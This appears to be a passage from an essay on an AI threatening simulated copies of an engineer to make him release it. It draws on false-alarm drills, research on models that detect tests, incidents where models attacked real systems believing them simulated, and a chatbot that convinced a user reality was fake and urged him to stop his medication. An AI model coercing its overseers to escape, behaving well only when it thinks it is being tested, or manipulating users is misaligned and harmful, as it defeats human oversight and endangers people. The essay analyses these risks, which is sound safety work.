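The officer refused to speak to the Commission, so Wiley leaves open the possibility that the officer knew it was a drill and sent the live alert by accident. A state investigation found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before (Fung and Berman, 2018, *Hawaii’s false missile alert sent by a worker*). His mistake is therefore weak evidence of how most people would react, especially as his colleagues heard the same recording and correctly concluded that it was a drill.

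The drill also had to contain some sign that it was a drill, because the officer should send the live alert in a real attack, but in a drill he should send a test message that goes only to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. An AI testing a copy of the engineer can leave out any such sign, because the copy can't do any damage outside the simulation. The Hawaiian agency could have reduced the need for a sign by running drills on a terminal that couldn't reach the public. Afterwards it asked its supplier to separate the test and live versions of the software more clearly, and required two officers to approve every alert.

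### Deterrence when an alarm may be a test

Realistic drills make a real alarm harder to believe. Suppose officers go through 20 convincing drills a year and expect a real attack once a century, or one attack for every 2,000 drills. If an alarm feels exactly like a drill and they have no other information, the chance that it is real is 1 in 2,001, or about 0.05%. The drills affect the officers' credence much as the copies affect the engineer's, except that the officers remember their earlier drills and he would remember no earlier tests.

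This could weaken deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack by convincing its enemy that it would strike back. If its officers usually assume that an alarm is a test, the enemy may hope to destroy their missiles before they realize the attack is real. The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser at the time of the 1979 alarm, as saying that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

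But doubt also keeps a country from retaliating against an attack that never happened. How much doubt weakens deterrence depends on whether the country has to decide before the missiles land. If it has submarines that would survive an attack, it can wait for proof, and the enemy knows that the delay won't prevent retaliation. A country that would lose all its missiles in the first strike can't wait if it wants to retaliate, so it is in more danger both from false alarms and from staff who ignore real ones.

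The engineer is more like the second country. The AI can give him a deadline, and if he is a copy, he may see no proof of it until the torture starts. Staff in 1979 could check satellites and radars that the exercise tape hadn't affected, but a copy of the engineer would have no such independent source.

The engineer's two possible errors also have very different consequences. The Hawaiian officer may have given people a terrible 38 minutes, but his false alert could be corrected by text message, unlike a retaliatory missile strike. If the engineer lets the AI out because he wrongly thinks he is a copy, he may be unable to undo it. This is another reason to require a second person's approval, as Hawaii now does, even though an AI could claim to have copied both people.

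### AI models that suspect a test

An AI model that could recognize tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave well in them and badly elsewhere. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at this. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 often worked out exactly what a test of its values was for.

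Models seldom mention in their answers that they suspect a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test. Yet when a test question was paired with an ordinary one, a pattern of activity inside each model could be used to identify the test question more than 70% of the time. The two kinds of question came from different collections, so some of this may reflect a difference in style. The pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence about what a model has detected. But artificially strengthening the pattern in four of the models could make them mention tests more often.

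A model can suspect that it is being tested without being able to tell tests from real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a figure Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, the model's internal activity seemed to connect a suspicion of being tested with a choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. All of these transcripts came from tests, so a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100% even if it couldn't tell the difference. As cheema points out, the figure also doesn't show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse.

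In 2026 some models made the opposite mistake and treated real people as simulated. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the people were simulated may therefore be no better a guide to why it acted than the explanations Milgram's participants gave afterwards. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

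People can also cause a model to mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. According to the instructions Claude received, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet.

These incidents suggest that making an AI doubt that its world is real may not restrain it. Nelson and Matolcsi expect an AI in doubt to spare people because it thinks the simulators will reward it. But in a cybersecurity test, a model does well by breaking into systems, so if it decides that everyone is simulated, it has one less reason to hold back. Such doubt could make an AI more or less restrained, depending on what it thinks the testers want and whether it cares about the people who would be hurt if the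 situation were real.

### When a chatbot says the world is a simulation

An AI can persuade someone that they are in a simulation without simulating anyone. In June 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a Manhattan accountant who had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. He was upset about a breakup when he asked it about the simulation hypothesis. The chatbot later told him that he was living in a false world and was one of the souls sent to wake it from within. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. On the chatbot's advice, he stopped taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and cut himself off from friends and family.

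When he later accused it of lying, the chatbot agreed and said it had done the same to a dozen other people. He had no better evidence for this confession than for its earlier claims.

A newspaper story about one accountant can't show how often such a claim would work. He had raised the subject himself and spent many hours a day with a chatbot that encouraged him, whereas the engineer would be reading an unwelcome message from a system he is employed to distrust. The accountant also came to doubt the whole world, rather than wonder whether he was a copy of somebody in it. But he did change his behaviour because of text on a screen, just as Roko's basilisk reportedly gave someone nightmares although no such AI existed. If an AI could send its threat to a thousand guards, any of whom could let it out, it would need to convince only one.

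### What philosophers think of the premises

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the results of a 2020 survey of philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries. Of the 7,685 people they invited, 1,785 completed it. Several of its 100 questions bear on the engineer's argument. The percentages below count everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and leave out people who skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it.

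| Question | Answers | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes 79.5%, scepticism 5.4%, idealism 6.6% | Whether ordinary doubts about reality are serious |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Yes 39.2%, no 26.8% | Whether a copy would have experiences |
| What should Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads be? | One third 27.7%, one half 18.6%, other 53.4% | How likely the engineer is to be a copy |
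| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | Yes 27.5%, no 54.2%, other 18.4% | Whether to fear for a future copy as for yourself |
| What should you do in Newcomb's problem? | Take two boxes 39.0%, take one 31.2%, other 30.2% | Whether the engineer should give in |

Philosophers come closest to agreement on the external world, but they disagree about why scepticism about it is wrong. When asked for the strongest reply, 22.8% chose a pragmatic one, 22.1% chose the reply that a real world best explains our experiences, and 18.9% chose an externalist one. No other option reached 14%. A reply that works against ordinary scepticism can still be no help to the engineer. For example, once he believes that the copies exist, the best explanation of his experiences is a world containing one original and a million copies, but he still can't work out from this which of them he is.

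Of the philosophers surveyed, 67.1% said that in Searle's Chinese room, the man following the rule book, or the system he is part of, doesn't understand Chinese. But only 26.8% denied that any future AI would be conscious. Many philosophers apparently accept that running a program isn't enough for understanding without concluding that machines can never have experiences. The survey was done two years before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show whether talking to newer models has changed anyone's mind.

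The Sleeping Beauty results are the most striking for the engineer, because the two main answers go with the rules that disagree so widely about whether he is a copy. A credence of one third goes with SIA, and one half goes with SSA and the narrow reference class. Only about 430 people felt familiar enough with the problem to answer. Of these, 119 preferred one third, 80 preferred one half, and more than half endorsed neither. Philosophers therefore offer him little help in estimating the probability that he is a copy, on which his decision may depend.

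Some might tell him that there is no single right number. When asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, 70.2% said yes. People who hold that view could accept Adlam's claim that no division of credence between an original and a copy is more rational than another, but they could also think that a few questions have only one reasonable answer.

Most respondents thought that replacing your brain with a digital emulation would kill you. Fewer thought this of a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an identical one from new matter: 40.1% considered it death and 35.2% considered it survival. This suggests that some respondents object more to becoming digital than to being copied. Whether a person survives being copied affects whether the engineer should fear for future copies as he would for himself, but not whether he should fear that he is already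 a copy.

The split over Newcomb's problem affects whether he should give in. People who take two boxes, the more popular answer, usually favour causal decision theory, which implies letting the AI out in the earlier example with 999 copies. The survey doesn't show how many two-boxers would accept this implication, or how many would still take both boxes if they thought they might be the predictor's simulation.

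Multiplying the percentages would not show how many philosophers accept the whole argument, because their answers to different questions may be related. Bourget and Chalmers don't present the majority view as a guide to the truth. The survey had no question about the premise that the AI would carry out its threat.
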